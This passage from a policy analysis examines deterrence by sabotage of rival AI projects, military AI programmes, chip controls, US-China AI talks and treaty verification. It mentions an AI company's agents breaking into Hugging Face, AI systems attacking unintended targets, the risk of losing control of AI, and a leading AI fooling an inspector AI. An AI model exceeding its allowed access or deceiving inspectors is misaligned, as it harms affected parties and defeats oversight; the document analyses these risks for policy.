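Delaney, whose article draws on criticism by researchers at RAND among others, divides the argument into three premises, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads. The premises are that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, that China then sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and that the United States backs down. He gives these premises probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it hold, for a joint probability of about 25 percent. These are personal judgements. Lowering each by 10 points would reduce the joint probability to 15 percent, and raising each by 10 points would increase it to 39 percent.

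China can probably follow American AI progress, because it has capable spies and American AI companies are unlikely to keep them out. AI has also improved fairly steadily, so China would probably notice if automated research began to speed up progress. But a government can know how good a model is without knowing how it will affect the balance of power. MAIM also works best if the balance shifts over months to years, which Delaney thinks would probably give China time to respond.

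A government could also hide the most important discoveries more easily than the machines that run them. Satellite photos can reveal a data centre but not whether the company using it has found a much more efficient way to train models.

The leader could try to protect its work from sabotage by moving it underground or spreading it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. Their argument is good for the next few years, when the largest projects need enormous buildings, but weaker for a trained model, because its owner can keep copies in many places. Destroying a data centre would remove the computers but not the model.

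Cyberattacks would probably cause shorter delays than physical attacks. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they notice a problem, they can go back to a copy from before it began. Stuxnet, an earlier cyberattack, set Iran back only briefly. Undetected sabotage could delay the leader much longer, because its developers might spend months training a model that never performs well and not know why.

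A follower that relies on cyberattacks has to use its weaker AI to break into networks that the leader's better AI defends. As the lead grows, the follower has more reason to attack, but cyberattacks, its safest option, become less effective. It might then attack earlier than it otherwise would, or escalate to missile strikes.

Red lines are hard to set for an AI project because it becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event. The side that is ahead can add computers and automate a little more of its research each month, so its rival never has an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague thresholds can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A rival could also show where its limits are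 by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because a single flight changes very little, so NATO can tolerate one intrusion and respond to the next. A state that tolerated one more improvement in AI might then be too late to respond.

**Risk of war.** Cyberattacks between great powers are already common, but missile strikes on another country's companies are far outside normal behaviour. AI data centres also serve banks and armed forces, so an attack on them could seem much broader than the attacker intended. China might prefer to trust that it can catch up rather than attack. The American public would probably rather negotiate than risk nuclear war for supremacy, but Delaney thinks leaders who see concessions as weakness might still prevail. Those leaders might also think China is bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings"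 came to little.

The surest method he lists, and the most dangerous, is to set off a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. These could damage electronics across the United States and set back AI by years, but an American president would have to decide within minutes whether they were the start of a larger nuclear attack.

### What armed forces are building

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon said it wanted an "AI-first" force and set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. One project, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to directing attacks. If the Pentagon met its 30-day goal, it would benefit from a lead in AI models much sooner. But giving staff access to a new model is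 far easier than connecting the model to weapons and sensors, because that connection still requires testing and training.

The US Army also wants agents that attack computer networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Sam Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents are supposed to "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise the targets they identify. Until now, soldiers at computers have done most of this work. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls the plan "incredibly dangerous", pointing out that AI systems have already attacked targets that nobody meant them to attack.

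ECHOTRIBBLE supports Dubber and Lazar's forecast that states will build autonomous cyber agents. But it is at an early stage, and a document for contractors describes what the Army wants to buy rather than what it has. The contractors will still have to solve the problems that make military operations harder than theft, such as avoiding alert defenders and making a particular system fail at the planned time.

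China's public documents show a similar ambition with fewer details. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war in which AI helps control weapons and decisions. In 2024 China created a separate Cyberspace Force. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and for ways to counter an enemy's. None of these documents shows that China's leaders expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage. They are equally consistent with Horowitz's view that every major army will need large numbers of accurate, cheap weapons.

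### Controls on chips and models

The United States is also trying to keep its lead by limiting China's access to advanced AI chips. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. Bessent, who was defending the government's policy, said those efforts were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

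The government also applied a temporary export control to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Such a control can stop foreigners from buying access to a model but doesn't prevent theft of the model itself.

In the example of the weaker state, these controls make it harder for China to catch up, which gives it more reason to fear a decisive lead and so to consider sabotage. But they also make China less able to exploit any American model it steals. A government that relied on them would do well to combine them with some form of reassurance.

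### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. The two sides then announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to hypothetical systems.

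The case for the channel is strong because Beijing could easily mistake an accident for a military attack if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who warns that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A phone call alone may not be enough, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Records of what the agents did would be more convincing, but handing them over might reveal how the model works. MAIM would make the problem worse, because a state that practises covert sabotage gives its rival good reason to disbelieve its reports of accidents.

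The channel also depends on governments finding out about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks word of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

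The governments scheduled the second round for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Beforehand, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which listed what Chinese negotiators hoped to discuss: a shared definition of a major risk, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to do so. The account also called for more countries to have a say. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

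The clearest public result of November's diplomacy came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions no limit on weapons. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war.

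Trump and Xi's pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI would still allow a great deal of autonomy. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If one approval is enough, an officer could launch ten thousand drones and let them choose their own targets, or release ECHOTRIBBLE's agents into an enemy network and let them decide how to proceed. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the pledge would work as of 28 November.

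Broader limits look much less likely. Amodei's September essay called for coordination on the pace of AI development, but Beijing dismissed his warnings about China as fearmongering. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chan considers an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". One reason, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is that the United States wants to keep its lead while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the present positions.

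Hendrycks and colleagues object to voluntary pauses because a pause is meant to begin when a model shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, and armed forces want those abilities. Delaney is somewhat more hopeful about a deal made under pressure. He reasons that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down.

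### What inspectors could check

Cold War treaties relied heavily on counting large objects, such as missile silos and bombers, that satellites could photograph. Data centres are the closest equivalent in AI. The largest have their own power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

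Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether the owner was breaking the agreement. This could protect trade secrets that a human inspector might reveal. They call the idea speculative, and it would be hard to apply if one side had much better AI. The leader might be able to fool an inspector built by the follower, and the follower would have little reason to trust one built by the leader.

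Inspectors could probably detect a very large robot programme, because it would need many huge factories and far more precision gearboxes than the world makes today. But a humanoid robot built for warehouse work may look the same as one built for the army. Drones are harder to count because small workshops can make them.

An agreement to limit the number of cyber agents would be almost impossible to verify, because an agent is a set of files that its owner can copy or hide in moments. Governments could more realistically agree on conduct, for example by promising not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems. Investigators can sometimes discover a violation and trace it to a country, though often slowly and without proof that would convince everyone.

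The pledge on human control has a similar weakness. A drone that waits for an officer's permission can be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove that requirement by changing the software on the first day of a war. Inspectors could check training and procedures in peacetime, which would give some evidence of the army's plans but wouldn't guarantee that it would follow them.

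### Comparing the options

A government that takes the prospect seriously can try to develop such AI before its rival does, threaten to sabotage its rival, protect itself or agree on limits. These policies rest on different assumptions about how much AI can do.

| Option | What it assumes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Race for a decisive lead | The lead lasts, the leader controls its AI, and nuclear weapons don't cancel the advantage | Rivals attack early, or the leader cuts corners on safety |
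| Deter by threatening sabotage | Rivals can see the danger in time and cause lasting delays | Sabotage grows into war |
| Harden defences | Modest measures can limit the damage from hacking, robots and disarming strikes | Owners adopt the measures too slowly, or AI overcomes them |
| Agree on limits | Both sides fear the race more than they hope to win it, and can detect cheating | One side cheats in software |

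Of the possible responses, racing depends on the most assumptions. If rivals can steal models or copy them within months, a country might take great risks for a lead it never gets to use. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. They also expect a government-run superintelligence project to attract sabotage, because satellites could easily spot the site. Racing makes more sense for a government that believes its rival will race regardless and would be more dangerous if it led.

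Sabotage is more practical under the fast version of the claim than the slow one. Before a rival has trained a decisive model, a few data centres may hold most of the computers it needs. Once the rival has the model and is building robot factories, an attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites across the country, which would amount to an ordinary war. Threatening sabotage also makes little sense for a government that doubts AI could be decisive, since it would risk a war to prevent a lead it doesn't think matters much.

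Limits on data centres and large factories would be easier to enforce than limits on software. They could slow robot production and some of the research behind automated hacking, but they would not remove AI agents that already exist. A channel for reporting accidents requires much less of both governments, because neither has to give up a lead or believe that superintelligence is near.

The value of hardening depends less on which forecast is right than the value of other responses does. Power companies that install security patches and keep staff who can run equipment by hand are better protected against both today's criminals and far more capable AI later. Cheap interceptors are already useful against Shahed drones, and more submarines at sea would reassure a government even if nobody ever learns to find them. Such measures also make a rival's lead less frightening, which weakens the case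 for attacking first. Hardening data centres, however, protects models from theft but may convince a rival that the owner is preparing to race, and that the rival has to act before the defences are finished.
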